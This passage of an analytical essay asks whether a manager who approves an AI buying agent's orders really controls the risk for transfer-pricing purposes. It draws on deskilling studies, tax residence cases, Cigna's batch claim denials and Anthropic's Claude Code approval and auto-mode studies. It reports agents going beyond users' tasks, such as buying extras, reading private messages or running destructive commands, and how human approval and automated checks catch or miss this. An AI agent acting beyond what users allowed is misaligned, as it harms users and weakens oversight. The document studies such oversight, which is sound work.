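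These experiments mostly concern skills that people were still learning or practising, so they are more relevant to a successor who never buys appliances without the agent than to PrincipalCo's current manager, who has ten years' experience. Not all the results are negative. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI did better on a test after studying, and part of the gain remained a week later.

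The best-known evidence on whether experts lose existing skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres and looked only at examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

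Critics have found several weaknesses in this study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. It also reports that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before that period and 27.2 per cent after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate rose for three of the six and fell for the other three.

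Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. A manager who approves an agent's orders every day is more like the Polish doctors. Still, there is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill than that it takes one away from experts.

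### Whether practice and better tools can restore capability

If the skill fades because people stop using it, they may be able to keep it by practising. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls restoring the practice that AI displaced the most straightforward remedy in principle. Mitchell and colleagues recommend working regularly without AI and rotating between assisted and unassisted tasks. They also recommend having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and planting known errors in its output to test whether reviewers catch them.

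The best evidence that practice matters comes from outside AI. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise manual approach. American rules require recent practice in some jobs. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Simulations can sometimes replace real work, since medical trainees have learned some skills better in them than in traditional clinical training. None of this shows how much practice a person needs to keep overseeing an AI agent well.

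Better tools could help too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students. A plain chatbot tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17 per cent. According to Liu and colleagues, a version designed to support learning removed part of that harm. In another trial, with 968 participants, people who practised empathic communication with an AI coach improved substantially. Having the person do the work and the AI comment on it seems to protect skill. But a manager with 24 seconds per order cannot write every order herself, and if she did, PrincipalCo would lose most of the benefit of the agent.

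Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations would help, but doubt they are enough. Users rarely study explanations in detail, and explanations can be wrong. Some early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

Companies may have little reason to pay for practice. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a model of an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors. While the checker works, the organisation catches 99.3 per cent of errors with the best checker and 86.8 per cent with the weakest. But a better checker makes human skill less valuable from day to day, so the organisation with the best checker stops routine practice. When that checker first fails, the staff catch only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent in the organisation with the weakest checker. The figures come from assumptions, not measurements, but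 the reasoning does not depend on anyone being careless.

Training after a failure may also come too late. In the same model, if training takes four periods to take effect and staff lose a tenth of their capability in each period, the organisation must start with about 37 per cent more capability than it needs. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how they stay competent once AI does the routine work.

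The OECD does not specify how recent a decision-maker's experience must be, but the manager has to be capable when she makes the decision. Her ten years of buying appliances are therefore weaker evidence of capability after five years of approving an agent's orders. PrincipalCo could have her write her own orders for a few products each week before she sees the agent's, and later compare both with what the shops sold. This would give her practice and provide a tax authority with dated records of whether she could still do the job.

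## Deciding and signing: how real decisions are told from nominal sign-off

PrincipalCo's manager could know the appliance trade and have good sales figures and plenty of time, and still not decide what the company buys. Control over risk also requires actual performance, meaning that the person said to decide did make the decision. This is harder to prove than capability, because a manager who considers an order for ten minutes may leave the same approval in the log as one who clicks without looking.

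### What the OECD does not count as deciding

In paragraph 1.66, the OECD does not accept "a mere formalising of the outcome of decision-making" as proof of control over a risk. Its examples are meetings that formally approve what people elsewhere have already decided, the minutes of a board meeting, and signatures on documents. A group could produce all of these for a cash box by flying in a part-time director for a meeting every few months.

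A signature is still some evidence, since it shows who had authority and when they used it. To find out who made the choice, a tax authority has to look at what happened before the signature. HMRC looks for the point at which someone made the decision, and distinguishes this from the contributions that people in several companies may have made over a long period. HMRC also considers boards that repeatedly receive reports from their managers and approve what the managers propose. Depending on the facts, this may be real control or "mere 'rubber stamping'".

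The timing of approval also matters, because under paragraph 1.78 a company cannot take on a risk once the outcome is certain and no risk is left. The same reasoning applies when an AI agent orders 4,000 air fryers and then asks for approval. If PrincipalCo can no longer cancel the order, the manager's approval cannot be a decision to take the risk, although she can still decide how to respond to it.

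### Four cases on where a company is managed

Judges have had to separate deciding from signing in another part of tax law. A company formed abroad is resident in Britain if its "central management and control actually abides" there, a phrase from a 1906 House of Lords decision about the diamond company De Beers. Central management and control is usually found where the board meets. Disputes arise when the board meets abroad and someone in Britain tells it what to do.

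These cases apply a residence test, not the transfer-pricing test. A court deciding residence looks for where people run the whole company from, while a tax authority applying the OECD Guidelines looks for the company that controls a particular risk. None of the cases involves AI, but they are useful here because the judges examined closely what directors knew and did before they signed.

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called Wood v Holden. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell their chain of greetings-card shops without a large tax bill. Family trusts held about half of the business through an offshore company. On the advice of the accountants Price Waterhouse, the offshore company bought a dormant Dutch company called Eulalia in July 1996, and a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO became Eulalia's only director.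 Five days later, Eulalia agreed to buy the offshore company's shares in the business for £23.7 million, using an interest-free loan from the offshore company. In October, Eulalia sold the shares to an outside buyer for £30.8 million. If Eulalia was resident in Britain, the Woods owed about £12.3 million in tax.

Price Waterhouse had drafted the purchase agreement with the price already in it. The tribunal that first heard the case found no evidence that ABN AMRO had considered where that price came from, and held that signing as a formality was not management. The High Court reversed this decision, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The courts reasoned that ABN AMRO's representatives must have decided to sign the documents, since they had signed them, and that there was no evidence that anyone had dictated the decision. A management decision still counted as one even if it was badly informed.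 One of the appeal judges added that ABN AMRO had the right and the power to refuse. It had little reason to refuse, since Eulalia had almost no money of its own to lose.

The High Court judge, however, would not have counted directors who sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are".

In the First-tier Tribunal's *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009), a director did little better than that. Dieter Bock owned Laerstate, a Dutch company with a large stake in the British conglomerate Lonrho, and was also Lonrho's chief executive. He was one of Laerstate's two directors until August 1996 and handled its strategy and negotiations, largely from Britain. He then resigned, leaving Eduard Trapman as the sole director. In September, Trapman signed a notice that Laerstate intended to use its right to sell its Lonrho shares to the mining company Anglo American. He let the first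 possible sale date pass, then in late October signed a second notice that committed Laerstate to selling the shares for £258 million.

The tribunal did not believe Bock's claim that he had left the matter entirely to Trapman. In a letter written two days after the first notice, Bock reminded Anglo's chief executive of a phone call in which Bock had announced that he would be selling "my shares". Nobody explained why an experienced businessman like Trapman would wait an extra 20 days for 258 million pounds. The tribunal concluded that Trapman had signed when Bock told him to, without considering the matter or having the information he needed to consider it. It would have held that Trapman made the decision if the two men had convinced it that Bock explained what he wanted and Trapman considered it and agreed.

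The tribunal learned much from routine papers that weren't written to prove who was in charge. Laerstate's London solicitors sent Bock a bill with an explanation, but sent it to Trapman without one. In March 1996 they faxed Trapman a notice that priced some Lonrho shares at £90.5 million and asked him to sign and send it by five o'clock. The tribunal found that they had given him no advice about it.

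The High Court of Australia's *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016) involved outright deception. Four companies that had profited from trading shares on the Australian stock exchange claimed that directors in Switzerland and Samoa managed them. The trial judge found that Vanda Gould in Sydney made the decisions. The main Swiss director, Peter Borgas, gave untruthful evidence and produced documents contrived to support it. In Samoa, employees of a firm that supplies company directors carried out Gould's instructions for one of the four companies, Hua Wang Bank. They knew nothing about the businesses the bank lent to, so they could not judge whether those businesses would repay the loans.

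Three of the companies argued that they could not have made any trades unless Borgas had decided to do what Gould wanted. Hua Wang Bank's lawyer argued that its transactions were so simple, and so clearly in its interest, that the directors didn't need to think about them. The High Court of Australia dismissed the appeals. It held that a board acting as a "puppet or cypher" does not manage a company, even if it holds its meetings correctly.

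The companies' argument about Borgas could apply to any approval button. A manager's click does not show that she chose the order, even if PrincipalCo's agent cannot send it until she clicks.

The Court of Appeal's *Development Securities v HMRC* (2020) concerned a tax plan in which nobody faked any documents. RPC's *Development Securities* (2021), a law firm's account of the case, says the Development Securities group owned subsidiaries and property worth less than they had cost. A large accountancy firm devised a plan to use these losses for tax, in which three new Jersey companies would buy assets from the group for more than their market value. Taxation's *Residence is matter of fact* (2021) explains that the plan would work only if the companies were resident in Jersey until 20 July 2004. Most of their directors lived there. PwC's *News Alert on Development Securities* (2020) notes that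 the British parent company had recommended the purchases, which made no commercial sense for the Jersey companies.

The directors checked that the purchases were lawful, but the first tribunal held that they had simply followed the parent's instructions, so the companies were resident in Britain. A higher tribunal overturned this ruling, and the Court of Appeal restored it. The case is weaker authority than that result suggests. Collyer Bristow (2021), another law firm, reports that the appeal judges agreed that the higher tribunal's reasons were flawed, but disagreed on whether the first ruling might be wrong for other reasons. According to the tax publisher Ross Martin, one appeal judge shared the concern that the first ruling was a "significant departure" from earlier cases.

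### Taking advice and taking instructions

In all four cases, someone other than the directors thought of the transaction. ABN AMRO nevertheless managed Eulalia, because a director may accept another person's proposal and make it the company's decision. The Court of Appeal distinguished outsiders who propose, advise and influence from outsiders who dictate. But the same message can be advice to one director and an instruction to another, depending on whether the director could have considered it and said no.

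In Laerstate, the First-tier Tribunal described a scale from signing blindly to making an informed decision. The last column of this table extends that scale to a manager who approves an AI agent's orders.

| What the director does | Does the director decide? | A manager approving an agent's order |
|---|---|---|
| Signs without looking at the document | No | Clicks through the queue without opening the orders |
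| Knows what the document is, but lacks the minimum information needed to choose | No | Reads "4,000 air fryers" but has no idea whether the quantity or price is sensible |
| Considers the proposal with the minimum information, but less than a reasonable director would want | Yes, though badly informed | Knows roughly what air fryers cost and how they sell, but doesn't check the stock |
| Considers the proposal with enough information | Yes | Compares the order with the stock and recent sales before approving it |

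The tribunal's example of the minimum is some knowledge of whether the price is sensible, or some advice about it. Two managers looking at the same screen may therefore be at different points on the scale. Because the tribunal counts advice, an accountant new to the trade could perhaps reach the minimum by reading the agent's own statement that the price was the lowest of three, which would be a low standard for overseeing an agent.

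The OECD's standard is higher because it also requires competence in the particular risk. A manager who considers an order but knows too little to judge it well might count as managing a company under Wood v Holden and still not control the risk of unsold stock. The residence cases are therefore most useful for identifying failures of control, since an approval that would not count as a decision under their test is very unlikely to show control under the OECD's stricter one.

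In Laerstate, Bywater and Development Securities, the judges found that the real decision-maker was outside the official procedure (Bock, Gould and the British parent, respectively). But if PrincipalCo's manager didn't really choose the 4,000 air fryers, there may be no other person who did.

### The doctors at Cigna

Insurance provides an example with far more approvals and much less time for each. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong into Cigna, a large American health insurer. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

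The investigation describes a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or treatment. Software compares incoming claims with the list and picks out the mismatches. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials in batches, and the patient receives a letter with a doctor's name on it. Former employees said the doctors did not look at patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 denials took ten seconds.

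Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One of the patients, himself a doctor, had a blood test that found a severe vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the 350 dollars for it.

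Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx covers about 50 common, low-cost tests and procedures and helps it pay doctors faster. The review happens after treatment, so in Cigna's view it does not deny anyone care. Cigna also said the system is simple sorting technology and does not use AI.

PxDx applies a fixed list, so it is much simpler than an agent that plans its own steps. The people who wrote the list made real decisions about what Cigna would pay for. But they had not seen any particular patient, and the doctors who signed the letters had not looked at the patients' records.

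Cigna customers sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. Their health plans left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna had misread the plans by letting software make those decisions. At that stage a judge assumes the customers' account is true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

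### A test for nominal sign-off

Nominal sign-off is human approval that records a decision already made elsewhere and would have been given whatever the decision was. The test is whether the person would have refused to approve a bad proposal. If ProPublica's account is right, the Cigna doctors' approvals were nominal, because they signed denials without opening patients' records and so could not have refused when a record showed that a medical test was necessary.

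The OECD does not define formal approval in this way, and the judges did not rely on such a test. An English tribunal came close to one in Untelrab (1996), when it held that a board that does what it is told can still be in control if it uses its own discretion and "would have refused to carry out an improper or unwise transaction". In Laerstate, the First-tier Tribunal thought it unnecessary to ask what the directors would have refused, but it accepted that a director who enters an inadvisable deal because a shareholder wishes it has probably not made the decision himself.

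The tribunal's reluctance makes sense for a company that made a few large transactions many years earlier, because a judge can only guess what the director would have done with a different proposal. A business that approves 300 orders a day can plant bad orders in the queue to see whether the approver rejects them, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

A test of whether a sign-off is a real decision first has to specify what would make an order bad. In Development Securities, the directors would presumably have refused an unlawful purchase, but they accepted one that made no commercial sense for their companies. Their approval was a real check on whether the purchase was lawful, but only a nominal check on whether it was worth making. Similarly, PrincipalCo's manager might stop an order for 40,000 air fryers but miss one for 4,000 when the shops need only 3,000. Her approval may be enough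 to control the risk of a typing error, but not the risk of unsold stock.

An expert may approve everything because everything deserves approval. Suppose one in 10,000 of the agent's orders is bad. At 300 orders a day, a perfect reviewer would typically approve everything for more than six weeks before refusing one. Until then, her record would be identical to that of a colleague who never read the orders. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer is really deciding, unless the business also knows how many of the proposals were bad. If the business plants 20 bad orders and she refuses 18, she is making real decisions, even if she has never refused an order that wasn't planted.

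Another reviewer may read very carefully but have no power to refuse. Trapman was sometimes in this position. In September 1995 he noticed that the new draft of a letter about Laerstate's shares differed slightly from the version he had already sent, and he queried it. The First-tier Tribunal credited him with reading closely but found that he was acting as an administrator. If PrincipalCo's manager can only comment on orders, her approval is nominal. Her comments may still be valuable if they reach somebody who would stop a bad order, but then that person makes the decision. Formal authority to refuse is not enough if her superior reverses every refusal.

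An approval is real only if it depends on the merits of the proposal, and refusing some orders doesn't prove that a reviewer is judging those merits. Someone who rejects every tenth order without reading any would have a respectable refusal rate and stop a few bad orders, but would be no more likely to refuse a bad order than a good one.

### Why organisations drift into nominal sign-off

Companies rarely decide that their reviewers should stop reviewing, but it can happen as the number of approvals grows. A manager may start by approving 30 of an agent's orders a day, which she has time to check properly. As the agent proves reliable, the company gives it more products to buy, until she has 300 orders a day to approve, too many to check properly.

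Proper checking costs money every day, while the losses it prevents are occasional and hard to see. To check all 300 orders properly, PrincipalCo would have to pay for 18 more hours of work a day. At an assumed 40 euros an hour, that comes to 180,000 euros a year. This would pay for itself if it prevented a 2 million euro loss on unsold stock more than about once in 11 years. PrincipalCo knows the cost of the reviewers in advance, but not how often its agent will cause such a loss or how many of the bad orders a reviewer would catch.

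The manager also has an incentive to approve an order because that finishes the work quickly. If she refuses, she may have to explain why, find an alternative and deal with a shop that is short of toasters. A business can strengthen this incentive, for example with software that lets a reviewer approve 50 items with one click but requires a written reason for each refusal.

Cigna had financial reasons to keep its reviews short. ProPublica reported that when the company considered adding one more test to PxDx in 2014, it expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, so a long review by a doctor would have used up much of the saving. Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

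An approval can also have legal value even if the person giving it doesn't think about the decision. Price Waterhouse expected ABN AMRO to charge 10,000 guilders a year for running Eulalia, when 12.3 million pounds of tax was at stake. The courts held that ABN AMRO did make the decisions, but the gap between the two sums shows how much a director in the right country could be worth. Rules that require a human reviewer can create a similar demand for employees who just click to approve, as Dutch judges found when Uber drivers challenged their dismissals.

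Companies may respond to stricter rules by producing better records. After Development Securities, Carey Olsen's *Tax residency, corporate governance and directors’ decision-making* (2021) advised Jersey companies to ensure that directors actually make the relevant decisions and that the minutes properly record how. This is good advice, but minutes are much easier to improve than decisions. That is one reason to give more weight to records that nobody wrote as evidence, like the solicitors' bills in Laerstate. For an AI agent, such records might show how long the manager had each order open, and whether ServiceCo's team sends its warnings to her or to somebody else.

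### The person who takes the blame

A named approver also gives an organisation somebody to hold responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the system's reputation, and perhaps its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish does not claim that companies always arrange this deliberately.

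One of Elish's main examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and had not enough about how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand. She makes a similar argument about the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979.

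These few famous accidents cannot show how often people take the blame for machines, and the operators at Three Mile Island did not take all of the blame. The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought the operators' actions had made it serious, but also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room.

Experiments partly support the idea that people blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. People blamed the human more than the machine when both made a mistake, but when only one did, they put more of the blame on that one. A reviewer who approves an agent's bad order has arguably made a mistake too, so people may blame the reviewer more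 than the agent.

The concept can also excuse people who did have some control. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It seems unfair that only she faced charges, but she did have some control. A reviewer who has the time, information and authority to stop a bad order but doesn't bother to read it also deserves some blame.

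Nominal sign-off and the moral crumple zone often occur together, but they are different problems. A reviewer's approval may be nominal even if nothing ever goes wrong and nobody blames her. In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on a person who had little control, and tax law does almost the opposite. In the OECD's factory example, one company bears a loss from a risk that another company controls, and the tax authority moves the loss to the company in control. The Guidelines don't protect employees in this way. If the 4,000 air fryers don't sell, the manager can be blamed because her name is on the order, even if she had only 24 seconds to approve it.

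## Do people who approve an agent's actions decide anything?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tested whether more than a thousand people would refuse a bad proposal, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The judges in the residence cases could only infer from old letters and bills whether someone would have refused. The study measured this, though in programming rather than tax.

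### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user must approve these actions first. In the newer auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

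Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
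| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check because they rarely refused the commands it missed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to recognise too.

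The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, would produce this decline. Part of it may have a different cause, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts and are probably also more likely to miss a bad one.

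However, fatigue during the session cannot be the main explanation, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have already had the habit of clicking "approve". Others may have shown automation bias, which can lead people to defer to a machine from the first approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research from 1999, in which people cross-checked less when automation was present. It also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

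The study's design makes it hard to say how often programmers would approve such a command at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so none of their own work was at risk, and some may have reasoned that no command could do damage in a test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes are often less obvious. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the commands were the kind that the check is designed to block. The comparison therefore probably overstates how well the check works more than it understates how well programmers catch dangerous commands.

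The study is still strong evidence that people can give a required approval without deciding anything. Every tester had the authority to refuse, and the command was on the screen. The test for nominal sign-off is whether the approver would have refused a bad proposal, and about six in seven testers did not refuse.

### Permissions and plans

Anthropic's data show a similar pattern among ordinary users, who approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents.

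A plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants, while a prompt may show only a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt gave users too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, in some cases because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

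Many Claude Code users avoid the prompts too. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users who do this have made a decision, but it is to stop reviewing. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

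The 39 per cent figure shows that people who approve almost every command can still have a lot of influence over what an agent does. It does not prove that users judge plans well, since a user may reject a good plan to add a detail or because she has changed her mind. In the OECD's terms, choosing a plan is closer to deciding whether to take on a risk, and approving a command is closer to supervising how someone carries out that decision. PrincipalCo's manager might therefore make a real decision about putting 3 million euros into air fryers before Christmas, and then approve each order without much thought. That would not protect PrincipalCo against a bad order within a good plan, such as one to a manufacturer that is about to fail.

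Anthropic also used an AI model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in their work.

People working on their own projects do sometimes stop an agent. The earlier Anthropic article describes a test of the automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Some were included because an employee had refused them. The check missed 17 per cent of the 52 actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

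### Where review worked better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much better results with people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones and refused about 60 per cent of the others.

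Participants took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. This shows that people can quickly tell good actions from bad ones if the question is simple. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18. More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants were often reminded to be careful. They had also just answered questions about which kinds of actions they would want an assistant to take. An employee who approves an agent's purchases all year has none of these advantages.

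Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might well welcome. Only 12 per cent of these participants refused to allow the call, whereas 79 per cent refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

Yan also asked participants how much control they felt they had. Another group of 35 set general rules before the day began. This blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach, mostly because they chose to decide case by case and then approved it. They still felt about as much in control as the others. So if a tax authority asked PrincipalCo's manager whether she controls the agent's orders, she might honestly give the wrong answer.

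Lending and debt collection are closer to the decisions that interest tax authorities. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test of people who review default judgments, which are court rulings against debtors who have not responded to a claim. The reviewers check requirements such as whether the creditor owns the debt and whether it is too old to enforce. Those with AI assistance were more accurate on every requirement listed. On the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, accuracy rose from 78 per cent to just under 90 per cent. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than people who reviewed the same cases without it.

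These reviewers had specific legal requirements to check, and each case file contained the answer. PrincipalCo's manager could similarly check a manufacturer's price or the warehouse stock. But she can't look up whether the shops will want 4,000 air fryers, because that is still a forecast on the day she approves the order.

Reviewers who depart from an AI's recommendation do not always improve on it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. The judges were clearly doing more than approving whatever the score recommended, but their decisions in the other 30 per cent of cases were not necessarily better. In another study covered by the review, some judges outperformed the algorithm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar problem in lending. A loan officer may know something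 about an applicant that the model lacks, or may override a favourable prediction out of prejudice. A few decision-makers do better than the model, but nobody yet knows how to identify them in advance.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing

Suppose three reviewers each receive 1,000 orders from an agent and approve 970 of them. The figures are invented.

| How the reviewer works | Bad orders received | Bad orders refused | Good orders refused | Approval rate |
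|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every bad order | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3 per cent at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97% |
| Refuses any brand she hasn't heard of | 10 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The first reviewer controls the quality of the orders, and the other two stop almost nothing. In general, if *b* is the share of orders that are bad, *c* the share of bad orders that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of good orders that she refuses, then

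refusal rate = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*.

A company can read the refusal rate from its log, but control depends mainly on *c*. One known number cannot determine three unknown ones.

The company can estimate *c* directly from planted errors. For the reviewer who refused 18 of 20 planted orders, the estimate is 90 per cent, however many real errors the agent makes. The company can estimate *f* by also planting a few unusual but sensible orders. This would expose the third reviewer, who might otherwise look good if all the planted errors involved unfamiliar brands.

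Even a small test can identify a very inattentive reviewer. Someone who caught bad orders as rarely as Anthropic's testers did would have about a one in 650 chance of refusing at least four of five planted bad orders. Telling a good reviewer from an excellent one takes more planted errors. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent.

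The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands, so a tester who missed one would probably miss subtler dangers too, but a tester who caught one might have done so only because it was so alarming. PrincipalCo could plant an order for 4,000 air fryers when 3,500 are already in the warehouse. It should plant such orders rarely, because a reviewer who expects a bad order every few minutes will look harder than usual, as Yan's participants may have done. The software must stop a planted order from reaching a manufacturer if the manager approves it.

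Such a test shows whether the manager can stop a bad purchase, but not whether she decides what to do when the toasters have stopped selling, which is another part of control over risk. The test also has to be run while she is still approving the orders. A tax authority examining PrincipalCo three years later cannot plant errors in past orders, so without earlier test results it must rely on the company's records.

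### Time, questions and changes

The log of an approval system usually records how long each order was open. Very short times are good evidence against control. The Cigna doctors averaged 1.2 seconds, which is too short to read a patient's record. Long times are weaker evidence of control, because the manager may have left an order open while doing something else. What counts as short depends on the decision. Yan's participants could judge a lounge pass in 8 seconds, but PrincipalCo's manager needs about four minutes for an order.

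Review is less reliable when the queue is very long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and compares a system that sends a person five requests a day with one that sends 500. A malicious action late in the second queue is likely to get through, even if both reviewers are equally competent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says companies selling agents recognise the problem. It reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness in responses to an American government consultation, and that Microsoft proposed sending people only the uncertain or high-impact actions.

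Questions can show that the manager was thinking about the order. If she asks whether the air-fryer forecast includes last November's promotion, she has noticed a specific way the forecast could be wrong. If her only question is when the order will arrive, it doesn't show that she considered whether PrincipalCo should buy the air fryers. Even when she asks a good question, the answer can't affect her decision if she approves the order before anyone replies.

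Changes are better evidence than questions because PrincipalCo can compare them with what happened later. Suppose the agent proposed 4,000 air fryers, the manager reduced the order to 3,000, and the shops wanted 3,200. The agent was off by 800 and the manager by only 200. One such case could be luck, but if her figure was closer in 140 of 200 changed orders, she was probably improving them. If it was closer in only 100, her changes show that she had power over the orders, but not that she improved them.

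A retailer can make this comparison more easily than a bank. When a loan officer rejects an applicant the AI would have accepted, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. PrincipalCo also has a smaller version of this problem. When an appliance sells out, the company has no record of how many more the shops would have taken.

For tax purposes, the manager does not have to outperform the agent, since a competent buyer can make a decision that turns out badly. But a long record of changes that are no better than chance would raise doubts about her competence in handling that risk.

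### The OECD's draft on services

Tax authorities already look for evidence in ordinary business papers. The OECD's draft revision of Chapter VII of the Guidelines, on services within groups, describes such evidence in more detail. The OECD (2026) released the draft on 1 June 2026 and wants to align the chapter with the rest of the Guidelines without changing its general principles.

The draft concerns a narrower question than control over risk. When ServiceCo charges PrincipalCo for monitoring the agent, a tax authority wants to know whether ServiceCo did something of value to PrincipalCo. Tax specialists call this the benefit test. *Beyond cost plus*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that under the draft a written contract or the label "service fee" is not enough to prove that a service was provided, and that a service can exist without a contract.

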